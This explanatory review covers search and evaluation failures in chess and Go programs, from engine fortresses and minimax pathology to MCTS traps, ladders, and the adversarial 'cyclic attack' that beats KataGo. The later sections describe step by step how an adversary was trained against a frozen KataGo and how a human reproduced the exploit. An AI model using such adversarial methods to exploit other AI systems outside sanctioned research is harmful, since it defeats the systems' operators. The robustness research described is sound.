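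Every leading engine of the time took the queen. Rybka evaluated the resulting fortress as 6.74 to 6.80 pawns in White's favor at every search depth from 2 to 20 plies. White could have won by leaving the queen alone and bringing the king and knight round to attack a pawn on a5. That plan takes seven quiet moves before the capture, so White gains nothing until the 15th ply at the earliest, and then only a pawn. Taking the queen gains about six points immediately, which makes the engines' choice another example of Berliner's positive horizon effect.

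Guid and Bratko noticed that an engine's scores in a won position normally rise as it searches deeper, because the win comes closer, but that its scores in a fortress level off. They tested 12 of Dvoretsky's fortresses with Rybka and another strong engine, Houdini. In all 12, the scores stayed practically the same beyond a certain depth.

However, a flat score does not prove that a position is a fortress. In another of Guid and Bratko's examples, White seems unable to get through but wins by sacrificing two of the last three pawns. Rybka did not choose the first sacrifice at any depth up to 30 plies. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, it preferred the sacrifice from 17 plies on. The winning line was therefore within reach, but in its normal mode Rybka didn't select it for close enough examination.

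### Depth or evaluation

In a true depth failure, by contrast, searching deeper corrects the engine's evaluation. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous composed position in which White can force checkmate. At depth 30 the engine evaluated Black as ahead by 2.84 pawns. It found the mate, and switched its evaluation to a win for White, only at depth 37 to 39, although the mate was 30 plies long.

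Extra search helps much less with fortresses. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) uses a set of 53 fortresses and other blocked positions, many of them composed to confuse engines. A program counted as solving a position if its score after searching was close enough to the true result. The paper's table also includes Crystal, a modified Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses.

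| Program | Shorter search | Solved | Longer search | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 15 | 2 minutes | 42.3% | 20 minutes | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 2 minutes | 54.5% | 20 minutes | 58.5% |
| AlphaZero | 1 million visits | 40.9% | 100 million visits | 45.3% |

AlphaZero solved two or three more positions when given a hundred times as many visits. Crystal, a modified version of Stockfish, improved on Stockfish's two-minute result almost as much as giving Stockfish ten times the search time did. Crystal's fortress code may not account for all of that improvement, because Crystal also discards fewer moves.

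Zahavy and colleagues then changed the network and kept the search the same. A version of AlphaZero with a shorter training run solved 3.6 per cent of the positions with a million visits. When they started half of its training games from difficult positions, including these, without showing it the solutions, it solved 96.2 per cent. The improvement was mostly limited to positions similar to those in training. Of 17 positions left out of training, it solved 15 if it had trained on variations of them and only 2 if it had not.

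Misjudging a fortress is mainly an evaluation failure, but search can sometimes correct it. In one blocked position, AlphaZero's network predicted a win for White, and search corrected the prediction to a draw. In another drawn position, the network again predicted a win, but search changed the prediction to a loss. A search that continued to the end of the game would always get the answer right, but the fifty-move rule can put the end 100 plies away, and every capture or pawn move restarts the count.

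### What deeper search adds

Searching deeper still made engines much stronger. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson, one of Belle's two designers, played versions of Belle against each other that differed only in how many plies they searched. Each extra ply added roughly 200 rating points, with smaller gains at greater depths. Belle also won a playoff for the 1980 world computer championship against Chaos, one of the last programs that examined only selected moves. Marsland calls this win perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge. Plaat's doctoral thesis, available online as *Research Re* (2024), cites several other studies that link depth to better play.

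Search still greatly improves modern programs. Zahavy and colleagues report that AlphaZero plays chess about 1,000 Elo points worse without it. They also gave Stockfish 15 a set of 560 tactical puzzles that it could not solve with a very short search. It solved 99.0 per cent of them in two minutes per move and 99.9 per cent in 20 minutes. The extra time therefore removed about nine in ten of the remaining failures, compared with only about one in four on the fortresses. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of search, since the puzzles' solutions came from Stockfish analysis.

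### When deeper minimax search gives worse moves

Dana Nau's 1979 dissertation at Duke University reported a result similar to Schrüfer's finding that deeper search can do harm. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) describes Nau's result as showing that, for a large class of games and evaluation functions, a deeper search is less likely to find a correct move, which researchers call pathology.

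Minimax can multiply an evaluation function's errors. Suppose every position offers two moves, wins and losses are scattered at random through the tree, and the evaluation function mistakes one for the other 10 per cent of the time. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, so a one-ply search must score both of those correctly to recognise the loss. This happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the error rate on lost positions rises from 10 to 19 per cent.

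On won positions the error rate falls to about 7 per cent, because the search goes wrong only if it evaluates every winning move incorrectly and every losing move correctly. In a random tree of this kind, the share of won positions stays constant across levels if it is about 62 per cent. At that share, the average error is 11.7 per cent after one ply and 19.3 per cent after four.

Chess mostly avoids lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes a later analysis by Nau and colleagues, who found pathology strongest when a game offers many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation function uses few distinct scores. Chess offers many moves, but the other two conditions rarely apply. A player who is a rook ahead is usually still a rook ahead two plies later, and engines score positions in hundredths of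 a pawn. Abramson found another protection when he ran a game-playing program with two evaluation functions. The program showed pathology when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels.

Guid and Bratko describe an exception in the ending of king and rook against a lone king. When a 2006 version of Rybka searched 4 or more plies, it gave every winning position the same score, 4.92, so its scores didn't distinguish progress from aimless moves. In 100 games from positions where perfect play gives mate in 16 moves, Rybka searching 10 plies failed to win 19 within the 50-move limit. With a 2-ply search, it won every game from random positions in this ending. Later versions didn't have this fault.

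Nguyen and Ramanujan found signs that chess may be less forgiving than its smooth scores suggest. In about 40 to 50 per cent of the positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed the result. However, they took the result from the sign of a deep Stockfish score, so a drop from slightly better to slightly worse counted as a win turning into a loss. They also proved that a basic form of Monte Carlo tree search can become pathological even with a perfect evaluation function. The proof requires an extreme exploration constant, above 8,000 for a search of 1,000 visits, but their experiments produced the effect in a range of artificial games.

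### Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero

Humans now rarely win or draw against top engines with slow plans. Zahavy and colleagues mention one recent success, in which Nakamura drew against Mittens, a Chess.com program, using tactics similar to those he had used against Rybka. Improved evaluation has helped engines recognize some long-term advantages they used to miss. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) revisits a game in which Stockfish 8 missed AlphaZero's long-term advantages. In one position, AlphaZero was a pawn down with good compensation, and Stockfish 12 and 14 both scored the position as level.

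Stockfish has continued to misjudge fortresses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design, was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. Stockfish scored one position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions. Its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves, although a score above +3 normally means a win in more than 99 per cent of games. Without any search, a later network by Monroe and Chalmers gave the same position a 76 per cent chance of a draw and gave the only drawing move a probability of 93 per cent.

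In another game, White had a rook on b3, in front of its own pawn on b2, and Leela trapped the rook by pushing a black pawn to b4. Stockfish was searching hundreds of millions of positions, but its score did not turn against White until several moves later. Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn that made the trap possible and gave the position to their network again. Its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 40 to 17 per cent, even though White now had one pawn fewer, so the higher estimate had evidently depended on the trap.

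Hedinn Steingrimsson, a grandmaster, tested several of Leela's networks on fortresses in 2021, and even the best one failed on some after a million visits. According to Zahavy and colleagues' summary of his results, Leela had hardly explored the right move in many cases, and in others it found the move but misjudged the position.

These tests predate the 2025 and 2026 versions of both engines. If any of the old methods still works against Stockfish, it is most likely the fortress, which would save a draw from a bad position. Winning as Kasparov did is much harder, because the engine would also have to play without a plan for 30 moves.

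## Monte Carlo tree search, shallow traps and long ladders

Fritz and Rybka lost to plans that took dozens of moves. A program that uses Monte Carlo tree search can also miss a loss only a few plies away, because it spends most of its visits on the moves that look best so far and may barely search the one that leads to the loss.

UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", is an early form of the method that dates from 2006. It chooses the move with the highest value of

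Q + c·√(ln N / n).

The letters mean the same as in AlphaZero's selection rule, but UCT has no policy network, so the bonus depends only on visit counts. An untried move has n = 0 and an infinite bonus, so UCT tries every legal move at least once. It can still largely stop exploring a move after a few poor results. UCT produced the first program to play at master level on a small 9 by 9 Go board, but attempts to repeat its success in chess had failed, as Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) note in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*.

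### Traps a few plies deep

In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman had already proposed a reason for the difference. They define a player as "at risk" if one of the available moves would give the opponent a forced win. The position after that move is a search trap, and its level k is the number of plies the win takes. In a level-1 trap, the opponent wins immediately. In a level-3 trap, the opponent makes a move and then wins on the next one, whatever the player replies. A minimax search of k + 1 plies always finds a level-k trap, since it needs one ply for the bad move and k for the win.

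The definition covers only wins that an opponent could realistically calculate. Every chess position is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play, but a forced win that takes 80 plies and that nobody can find poses little practical danger.

To see how common shallow traps are, Ramanujan and colleagues took 200 grandmaster games and 200 games in which a program chose a third of the moves at random. They checked the positions after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies for traps that the player to move could step into. After 47 plies, about 12 per cent of the grandmaster positions and up to 15 per cent of the semi-random ones contained a trap of level 5 or less. They consider such traps very unlikely in Go, because the result depends on territory all over the board, whereas a chess game can end suddenly with the loss of the king.

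They then ran UCT on positions that contained traps and recorded its estimate for each move, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). A move into a trap should score −1. Each row below comes from a single board.

| Level of the trap | UCT's preferred move | Minimax's preferred move | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
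| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

UCT rated the trap below its preferred move on all four boards, so it would probably have avoided the traps. But on the level-5 and level-7 boards it rated a forced loss almost as highly as the best move, with a gap of 0.01 or less. Ramanujan and colleagues infer that UCT would have even more trouble with a "soft trap", which loses a piece rather than the game.

UCT may not have visited the bad move often enough. To test this, they started the search from the trap position itself, so that every visit went through it, and let UCT examine up to ten times as many positions as minimax needed. UCT soon recognised the level-3 trap, and its estimate fell to −1. For the deeper traps, the estimate generally stayed above −0.15, and in some cases even 50 times as many positions as minimax needed were not enough. UCT found the level-7 win in some runs, after examining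 about five times as many positions as minimax, but missed it in several others. The paper reports examples like these but gives no overall rate at which UCT misses traps.

UCT had searched deep enough in all these tests. In the level-5 trap, nearly 70 per cent of its visits went deeper than five plies. In the level-7 trap, nearly 95 per cent went deeper than seven, and some reached 20. The win was much closer than that, but UCT missed it because it selected the wrong lines to examine thoroughly. Searching longer in the same way mostly adds depth to the wrong lines.

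### How averages hide a forced loss

A forced win has to work against every defence. Suppose the attacker has 30 moves in the trap position, one of which wins, and the defender has 30 replies to that move. As long as one reply still looks playable, the search gives that reply most of the defender's visits, and the winning move looks no better than the other 29.

Suppose each of the attacker's moves has had 1,000 visits, with an average of 0, when the search refutes the last defence. Even if every new visit below the winning move returns −1 for the defender, the move needs 9,000 more visits to bring its average to −0.9. The trap position above it has 30,000 old results, so it needs 270,000 more visits to reach −0.9. In a deeper trap, the search must repeat this process at each of the attacker's moves in turn, and an upper level gets most of its corrective visits only after the level below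 has begun to change.

The UCT in these tests had no trained networks. A policy network can direct the search to a forcing move early, and a value network may detect that a king is in danger before the search proves it. AlphaZero also averages its results, yet it went unbeaten against Stockfish. In chess, good networks can therefore largely make up for averaging's weakness to shallow traps, as long as they detect the danger.

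### The worst case for UCT

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a tree that shows how badly averaging can fail. It involves only one player, but they say the results extend directly to two. At each of up to D steps, the player either stops and takes a known reward or continues. With D = 20, stopping at the first step pays 0.95, stopping at the second pays 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. A player who continues at all 20 steps gets 1.

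Every step towards the best reward therefore makes the alternatives look worse. Until the search finds the reward of 1, continuing yields on average at least 1/D less than stopping. The search continues only when the exploration bonus makes up for this difference. Chess engines faced a similar choice in Dvoretsky's fortress, and they took the queen.

Coquelin and Munos first analysed a version of UCT with a larger exploration bonus. They showed that before this version continues past a given step for the nth time, it must have visited that step at least n²/D⁴ times. When n is large, each additional step roughly squares the number of visits. Repeated squaring produces double-exponential growth, like 2^(2^D), which is about 4 billion when D is 5 and about 18 billion billion when D is 6.

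For D = 20 they calculated that the search would need at least 10^156,837 visits. That figure doesn't follow from their inequality, because their calculation starts from n = 2 and the inequality forces the numbers to grow only once n is above D⁴, which is 160,000 here. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) reports an oversight in the 2007 proofs and repairs them. The repaired bound is still double-exponential, but D is reduced by a term that grows with its logarithm, so the result is most informative about long chains. For ordinary UCT the bound is even worse, a tower of exponentials whose height grows in proportion to D.

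Orseau and Munos also extend the double-exponential bound to the search in AlphaGo and its descendants, including AlphaZero. Yet the tree for D = 20 has only 41 positions: 20 where the player chooses, 20 endings from stopping, and the final reward. A program that examined each position once would find the reward almost immediately. The search gets stuck because it keeps returning to endings it has already seen. Orseau and Munos point out that their bounds don't apply to an algorithm that avoids revisiting endings.

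The tree is an artificial example in which every clue is misleading. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) uses it to illustrate a rival search method, but warns that examples like this one do not show that the method is better in general, particularly in games against an opponent. Such examples do show that averaging alone does not guarantee a timely discovery.

Coquelin and Munos proposed a safer version of UCT with much larger bonuses near the start of the tree. It avoids the extreme delays in finding a hidden reward, but it gives up much of the selectivity that makes UCT useful. It divides its visits almost evenly between the two actions for a time that grows exponentially with D, even if one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0.

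### Ladders

Go has forced sequences that are much longer than these chess traps but hardly branch at all. The best known is the ladder, often the first tactic a beginner learns:

1. The attacker puts a group in atari, so it has one liberty left.
2. The defender's only escape is to play on that liberty. The extended group now has two liberties.
3. The attacker fills one of them, and the group is in atari again.

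The pattern repeats and moves diagonally across the board. If it runs into the edge or more of the attacker's stones, the defender runs out of room and the attacker captures the whole group. If it runs into one of the defender's own stones, the group usually connects to it and escapes, leaving the attacker's stones scattered and weak. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide whether a fight in one corner is worth starting. If each player makes 30 moves, the outcome is 60 plies away.

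Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, studied how a self-trained program learns this pattern. ELF OpenGo is Facebook's open-source version of AlphaZero, and an early model won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The team had this model play on a public server for Go programs and collected 100 games that contained ladders. They took the position from each game where the ladder was decided and used these positions to test a newer model at many stages of its training.

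The newer model's error rate on ladders rose and fell throughout training, and the model was still making mistakes late in the run. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Tian and colleagues conclude that the model "never fully mastered" ladders. In the games against professionals, the early model's estimate of its chances sometimes dropped suddenly, and they give ladders as an example of the cause. The professionals could not hold on to the advantage.

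Even in a ladder, Monte Carlo tree search spends some of its visits on other moves. Suppose 80 per cent of the visits that reach each position continue down the ladder. With 1,600 visits, the search gets about 33 plies down before the visits run out, and with 6,400 it gets about 39. Quadrupling the visits adds only about six plies, which would be enough to read some ladders to the end but not the longer ones.

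The search would not have to read so far if the network could judge a ladder from its first move. Tian and colleagues suspect it can't because it is a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbouring patches. They think such a network has no natural way to represent a ladder and memorises particular cases instead. Facebook AI (2019) adds that each increase in ladder length probably requires more training. Nobody tested this explanation directly in that work, but it fits the unsteady error rate. Ladder mistakes are evaluation failures that a deeper search can correct, but they persist when the ladder extends beyond the search's depth.

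### KataGo's hand-coded ladder reader

In KataGo, ordinary code works out the ladders and passes the results to the network as part of its input. According to Wu, the network receives 18 grids of yes-or-no information about the board. Three mark the stones that a ladder can capture, in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier. A fourth marks the moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. The network still has to evaluate whether capturing those stones is worthwhile, but it does not have to predict how the ladder ends.

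Wang and colleagues, who drew on discussions with Wu, say that this solved the problem in KataGo. Other programs still misread ladders even with thousands of visits per move. The ladder inputs' contribution to KataGo's overall strength is less clear, because Wu removed them only together with the program's other Go-specific aids. Without any of these aids, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same rating.

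Some Go programs also miss captures that are only one or two plies away. Wang and colleagues describe a program that failed to recognise that very large groups in slightly unusual positions could be captured on the next move. An intermediate human player would have seen this. KataGo reduces this risk with more hand-coded inputs, which mark stones with one, two or three liberties. Lack of search depth can't explain missing a capture so few moves away, so either the network misjudges the group or the search gives the capturing move too few visits.

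These repairs were possible because programmers already knew about each weakness and could write a short, exact procedure for it. Wang and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't help with flaws that nobody has noticed or that are too difficult to code by hand. Self-trained programs in general still have the problem. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders as an example of their imperfections.

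### Lee Sedol's move 78

The most famous blunder by a program of this kind came in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo ran on about 1,200 CPUs and 200 GPUs, according to lecture slides from the University of Alberta (2016). It had won the first three games before the blunder and went on to win the match 4–1, as Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, records in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

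Lee played white in game 4. His move 78, in the middle of the board, surprised the commentators. During the game, Hassabis posted that AlphaGo "got confused on move 87", a message quoted in 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo*. He then corrected this, saying the mistake had come on move 79, AlphaGo's reply to Lee's stone.

According to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis explained that AlphaGo's "realisation" referred to the output of its value network, which was around 70 per cent at move 79 and "dived on move 87". AlphaGo never recovered, and it resigned.

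These statements establish the moves, the two readings of the value network and the eight plies between them. Hassabis judged that move 79 was the mistake, which implies that AlphaGo had a better reply. The reasons given for the error are later interpretations. Lee said after the game that AlphaGo had difficulty with certain unexpected moves. A common explanation is that the policy network gave Lee's move such a low probability that AlphaGo had hardly examined it in advance.

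That could explain why AlphaGo allowed move 78, but it can't fully explain move 79. By then the stone was on the board, so AlphaGo could spend its whole search on the resulting position. The value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 per cent. If Hassabis was right about the mistake, that estimate was much too high once AlphaGo had played move 79, so evaluation was at least part of the problem.

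Selection probably contributed as well. The value network gave a low score to the position at move 87, only eight plies after move 79. If AlphaGo's search had followed the same moves, it would have reached that score in time. It may not have followed them, or may have visited them so rarely that the low score hardly changed the average. The two published readings aren't enough to tell which happened, but a record of where the visits went on move 79 would be.

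Eight plies is a short distance for a program that searches selectively, so depth is the least likely cause. The delay measures how long the position took to change into one that the value network scored correctly, not AlphaGo's search horizon.

### A board that Black wins by following one rule

Wang and colleagues built a position by hand to test whether KataGo could carry out a simple plan over many moves. Black's stones form separate columns, with two empty points between neighbouring columns. If Black connects them all, they surround a large white group on the right side of the board, and Black captures it and wins.

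Black can always connect the whole chain of groups by following one rule. If White plays on one of the two points between a pair of groups, Black immediately plays on the other and connects them. If White plays anywhere else, Black connects any pair that is still separate. White needs both points to cut the chain, and Black always replies before White can take the second. A human player can follow this rule without looking far ahead, but KataGo lost 40 per cent of its games as Black when it played this position against itself.

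Wang and colleagues conjecture that the position is difficult because Black must play for so long without a mistake. If Black fails to answer a threat once, White fills the second point and the chain can't close. They compare the position to a standard machine-learning exercise in which an agent walks along the edge of a cliff and one wrong step ruins the walk. Even if Black missed each of 20 threats with a probability of only 2.5 per cent, it would lose about 40 per cent of the games.

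The figure may also understate the weakness, because White was KataGo too and had to notice a missed connection to punish it. An opponent who knew the trick would win at least as often, and probably more often.

The conjecture doesn't explain why KataGo would miss a connection at all. The cut is only two plies away, after Black's careless move and White's second stone, so any reasonable search can reach it. But to avoid the cut, KataGo has to score that position as much worse than the one in which Black connects, and the difference comes from capturing a white group, which may happen dozens of plies later. The most likely cause is therefore an evaluation error, which only a search deep enough to reach the capture would correct. Wang and colleagues don't report how the result changes with more visits, so the position doesn't show how deep that search would have to be. The position is also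 unlike anything in a real game, and an opponent would first have to get KataGo to play into it.

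## The encircled group that KataGo believes is safe

Wang and colleagues also trained a program that leads KataGo from an empty board into a losing position. KataGo builds a large group of stones that closes into a ring, known as a cyclic group. The other program surrounds and captures the ring, which KataGo scores as safe until it is too late to save.

### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their program, the adversary, against a copy of KataGo, the victim, that did not learn from the games. The adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

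The researchers allowed themselves to run KataGo's network on any position, but not to read its weights. The adversary's search used this access to choose KataGo's moves in the search tree, drawing each one from the probabilities given by KataGo's policy network. This method predicts KataGo's moves well when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches.

The adversary began training against an early version of KataGo because it started out playing randomly, and a random player almost never beats a superhuman one, which would have left it few wins to learn from. Each time the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a later version, and then to the strongest version with increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

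A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo's network to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo with a rule that forbids early passes, and the attack then failed in all 1,000 test games. *Cyclic attack*, a page on the project's website, explains that they wanted to force the adversary to learn something more interesting. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14 per cent of the computation that had gone into KataGo. This adversary learned the cyclic attack and won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting they estimate to be much stronger than the best human players.

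The new adversary is a poor Go player, so it does not beat KataGo by being better at the game overall. *Human games*, another page on the website, records that Tony Wang, a novice and one of the paper's authors, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

### One game from bait to capture

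Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert player, analysed a typical win. KataGo played Black, and a late but not final version of the adversary played White. According to *Game analysis*, KataGo used 1,600 visits per move and the adversary used 600.

White's first moves are odd and weak. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent, and Pelrine agrees that a human would have a large advantage from that position in a high-level match.

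At move 20, White starts to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead, and a human would see the moves as wasted. White plays most of its other stones near the edge, on the second and third lines, which leaves Black in control of the centre. Pelrine suspects this helps White later. KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can ignore several White moves there, and doing so would usually be right.

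At move 74, White begins to use the dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, Black's stones around them join into a ring, and White gradually closes in from outside. To a human, the ring looks very different from an ordinary strong group. It has White stones on both sides, it needs two eyes or a way out, and White is filling the ring's liberties. Black is far ahead and can easily give up a move elsewhere to make the ring safe.

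KataGo could still have saved the ring at move 189. Pelrine marks a simple move that would have done it. He says the move would be trivial for any human of KataGo's usual strength, and someone who had played for only a few months might find it. Black would then have won by a huge margin. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that no move could save the ring.

The game went on for another 109 moves and ended on move 298, with Black 83.5 points behind. The patch keeps KataGo from passing early, so even a hopeless game usually runs until the board is full, and the 109 moves therefore don't measure how far away the capture was.

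Wang and colleagues also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In each, it had built a ring or come within one stone of doing so. In four of them, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let KataGo escape. Some of these failures occurred because the adversary's search predicted KataGo's moves without allowing for KataGo's own search. It therefore predicted no defence and delayed the capture. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. Those moves may not show that KataGo had detected the danger, because a player far ahead might make the same moves to tidy up.

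### A human carries out the plan

Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and then beat several programs himself, without any help from a computer during play. His plan had these steps:

1. Set up a small group and let the program surround it, so that the program's stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring from the outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the program defends.

Throughout the game he also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the result.

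He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that an unrelated operator ran on the KGS Go server. It was the strongest program available there at the time. He also captured the ring in the remaining game, but the program still had enough points to win. He also beat the same program after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. With nine stones, a human professional would beat practically any opponent. For comparison, the Korean professional Shin Jinseo took two stones against KataGo in a game Lantz describes.

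Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, at 100,000 visits per move. The KataGo game used a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament. The table shows the stages of four of Pelrine's wins by move number.

| Opponent | Bait group in place | Ring surrounded | Program has lost the ring and resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | 36 | 122 | 210 |
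| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | 61 | 156 | 199 |
| JBXKata005 | 41 | 133 | 237 |
| JBXKata005 with nine stones | 38 | 141 | 227 |

After Pelrine surrounded the ring, 43 to 104 moves passed, and the programs could have rescued it for much of that time. In the game with nine stones, his encirclement had so many defects that the program could easily have made the ring safe or captured important White stones. In the game against KataGo, he arranged the position so that the best move was the one that completed the ring. Avoiding rings altogether would therefore sometimes mean giving up good moves. KataGo needed to detect later that the ring required attention.

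The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, while its search still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo's. Pelrine won 6 of 9 against Leela Zero, though his opponent had 4,096 visits and the adversary's had up to 40,000. He had evidently learned a general idea that did not depend on particular moves. Others have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

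### Confident until just before the capture

Wang and colleagues recorded KataGo's estimated chance of winning at every turn. For most of a typical game that KataGo lost, the estimate was above 99 per cent. It then collapsed, often only one move before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident. Its network had trained on thousands of such rings, which suggests that a network of this general type can learn to judge them better than KataGo's did.

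In one game, KataGo's forecast changed several times before it settled. *Game analysis* gives the readings for KataGo at 4,096 visits:

| Move | KataGo's forecast of its own win |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captured the ring on move 273, five plies after KataGo had put its chances at 99 per cent.

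Some of these swings may have been justified. They came during a ko, a shape in which the two players could take the same stone back and forth forever. To prevent this, the rules make a player move elsewhere before recapturing, and players use that move to make a threat. The ring's fate could have changed with each exchange. But each threat also delays the capture by two plies, as the pawn sacrifices in chess do, and these delays might have pushed the capture beyond the reach of KataGo's search. The forecasts alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

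### Breaking the ring with one stone

To find out which feature of the position misleads KataGo into making a high forecast, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken one. They gave these positions to the network without any search.

One pair of positions came from a real game against KataGo. Changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. This alters the score by at most one point and doesn't affect the winner, the safety of any group, the number of liberties or the best next moves. The evaluation should therefore hardly change, but it changed dramatically in many versions of KataGo. Swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones in a hand-built position gave the same result.

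This is the strongest evidence about the cause. The ring was already dead in both of these pairs, but the network misjudged it only when the ring was complete. KataGo was not searching, so neither search depth nor its choice of lines can explain the difference.

The researchers next looked inside KataGo's network, which passes the board through about 40 layers of calculation. Each layer produces 256 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each point on the board. The researchers subtracted the numbers for the broken ring from those for the complete one. At layer 26, two or three channels differed over the entire board, and earlier layers showed no comparable pattern.

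They then kept the position fixed and compared the old network with a later one that Wu had trained partly on positions with rings. The same channels stood out. In a third pair of positions, where the ring was safe, the difference was fainter. When the ring was broken in both positions and they moved an irrelevant stone, the channels showed nothing unusual, which rules out the possibility that they react to any small change on the board.

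Across all channels, the retrained network began to differ from the old one several layers before layer 26, most clearly from around layer 21. Wang and colleagues therefore caution that the problem may affect the channels in layer 26 without those channels being its root cause. They suggest intervening at this layer, but did not alter the channels to see whether the evaluation recovered. The experiments link the channels to the presence of a ring, but do not show what the network calculates there.

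### Counting the same liberties twice

Wang and colleagues report Wu's hypothesis that information travels through the network as if it were going around the ring, and that the network cannot detect when the information has returned to a point it already passed. The network would therefore count the same liberties more than once and score the group as very safe.

Wu gave a simplified version in a forum post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*. In it, a hypothetical procedure starts anywhere in a group, follows the stones in every direction, and adds up liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. This gives the right total for a group with branches but no loop. A ring has no ends, so the procedure keeps going around and counting the same liberties and eyes again.

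The error matters when two groups are racing to capture each other, because each player is trying to fill the other group's liberties first. Suppose Black's ring has 6 liberties and the White stones around it have 9, so Black loses the race. If the network counts the ring's liberties twice, the ring appears to have 12 and to be three liberties ahead. KataGo would then have no reason to defend it.

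The procedure would be good enough for nearly all of KataGo's training. Wu estimates that it works on more than 99.9 per cent of the positions in natural games. Even when a large ring appears, the group is often alive. A ring can live with eyes that would not keep an ordinary group alive, because the stones around each eye connect the long way round the board. Go players call such a group a two-headed dragon. Training therefore did little to push the network toward a more difficult method that handles rings correctly. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* similarly argues that KataGo learned something close to the human concept of a live group, which was good enough for training but failed under attack.

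Wu had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier, and both had great trouble with these cyclic groups. The attack's new element was a program that steered the game towards them. The team that trained this program learned about the weakness only from the result.

A rival explanation is that the network mistakes the inside of the ring for an eye and overlooks the strong enemy group there. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a Go forum thread, a participant argues against it using three positions. Enemy stones are surrounded in the same way in all three, but KataGo has trouble only with the one where the surrounding group connects back to itself. The participant adds that the error should appear whichever player owns the ring, because KataGo will overestimate the group's strength.

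These observations support the part of Wu's hypothesis that concerns the ring. The repeated counting remains a conjecture, because a network that misjudged eyes in rings, or treated every large ring as alive, could produce the same change when a stone breaks the ring. One could test the counting directly by finding where the network represents a group's liberties and checking whether the number grows when the group closes into a ring, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

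KataGo's hand-coded liberty inputs may explain why the correction comes so late. These inputs stop at three liberties, so the network gets an exact count only once a group is close to capture. Before that, it must work out the number itself. If Wu is right, the repeated counting would cause errors at this stage. This explanation would also fit a remark in the forum thread that KataGo, after some retraining, was still weakest on rings with many liberties left.

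A later experiment tested whether convolutional networks cause the miscount. KataGo, Leela Zero and the other affected programs all use this design, which Tian and colleagues suspected of causing ELF OpenGo's ladder mistakes. The explanation seemed plausible because information in a convolutional network has to travel around a large ring from point to point over many layers. *Vision transformer* describes a Go program built on a transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. The program played at about the level of the strongest professionals and won two of three games against professionals whom the researchers hired.

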